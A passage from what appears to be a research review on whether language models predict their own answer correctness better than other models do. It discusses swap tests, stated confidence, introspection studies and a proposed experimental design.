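The timing of the measurement may also explain why the test found no self-advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the models wrote at most 32 tokens, so they had to recall the fact almost immediately. On mathematics problems, they could write up to 2,048 tokens of working, but the classifiers used activity from before the working began. If a model makes a mistake in the seventh step, its activity after only reading the problem may contain no trace of that mistake. Measuring again after the working, or allowing no working, would show whether mathematics lacks a self-advantage or whether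 this test measured too early. The smaller mathematics set also had only 142 to 216 disputed questions for each pair of models, although the larger one had more than 2,500.

Private information is of limited use even for factual questions, because a model may have a strong memory that is false. In the medical tests of Yax and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for a random choice of four options, even where it reliably picked a wrong one. Such a model could use access to its own memory to predict its answer, but not to detect that the answer was wrong.

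Swap tests on behaviour don't settle whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does, perhaps partly because they test predictions of what a model will do, with no answer key involved. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but mostly on simple tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) also supports the idea that models have private access to their own behaviour. It reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped to predict that behaviour more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and found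 that neither had an advantage on claims about itself.

### What a test of stated confidence would need

Xiao's swap tests used the probability of a "yes" and Ashuach's used internal activity, so neither measured stated confidence. Both signals can hold information that a model's words don't reflect, as Miao and Ungar's work on internal activity suggested.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, came closest to a swap test on stated confidence. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. For every pair of models, they checked whether the one that said yes did better than the one that said no. The relationship was very weak, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.072 on one set of mathematics problems, where 0 means no relationship.

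For general knowledge, even this relationship disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. A strong model that usually answers yes and a weak one that usually answers no will produce a positive τ even if neither can tell which particular questions it will get right. In mathematics the relationship remained, but it came from pairs in which only one was a reasoning model. Many of the reasoning models had solved the problem before answering whether they could, and another model that read the same working might predict their success just as well.

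In six of the seven cases Moran and Whiting examined, the share of all 20 models saying yes also predicted a model's correctness better than that model's own answers over 20 attempts, and the seventh was a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUC was 0.75 using all the models' answers and 0.62 using its own. But Moran and Whiting did not train any of the models on its own record, so the results describe how models already state confidence and don't show what such training could teach them.

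Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, put records of a model's past tasks in its prompt. After the model attempted a task and stated its confidence, their method looked up 50 similar past tasks on which it had stated a similar confidence, and calculated the share that had gone well. The model then read some of these records and stated its confidence again, and the method averaged this new confidence with the share. Using another model's record instead of the model's own lowered the AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets.

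Zhang and colleagues also compared only attempts at questions that the same number of the other three models had answered correctly. The method still had an AUC of 0.79, and the AUC of the models' original stated confidence was 0.05 lower. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how hard a question is for all the models, though the matching is rough because three other models give only four levels of difficulty. Each model was also rating its own finished solution, and an outside reader might have seen the same faults in it. They didn't test this, because the judge was always the model that had done the task.

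A full test would start with two models, A and B, that have similar accuracy but different pretraining text. Researchers would grade both models' answers to a large set of questions, then train two copies of each model, one on its own graded answers and one on the other model's. All four copies would learn to state the percentage chance that an answer is correct, using the same questions and scoring rule. The graded answers would have to stay fixed. If training also changed how A answers, as it does when a reward covers both the answer and the confidence, the copy of B trained on A's answers would be learning from outdated ones unless the researchers kept supplying the latest.

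The copies should predict correctness once from the question alone and once from the question and answer, because Xiao's results are opposite in these two cases. If the answer includes reasoning, both models must read the same reasoning.

These tests also need to control for similarity between models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' statements about sentences with the probabilities they gave to those sentences. The statements matched the models' own probabilities no better than expected from the models' general similarity to one another. A swap test could include a second model trained on the same text as A from a different random start. If that model predicted A's errors as well as A did, A's apparent advantage in predicting its own errors would come from the shared training text.

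To deal with agreement between A and B, researchers could group the questions by how many models other than A and B answered them correctly. This removes much of the shared difficulty without picking out the questions on which B's own success is misleading. Stated percentages also cluster on a few round values, which produces many ties, so researchers should average each prediction over several samples.

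The test would need more than 2,000 questions to reliably detect a self-advantage of 0.02. With 2,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUC near 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.013, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Researchers should also record the internal activity of the same four copies. If A's activity predicted A's errors better than B's activity did, but A's stated percentages predicted them no better than B's, the training would have left A with private information that its stated percentages don't express.
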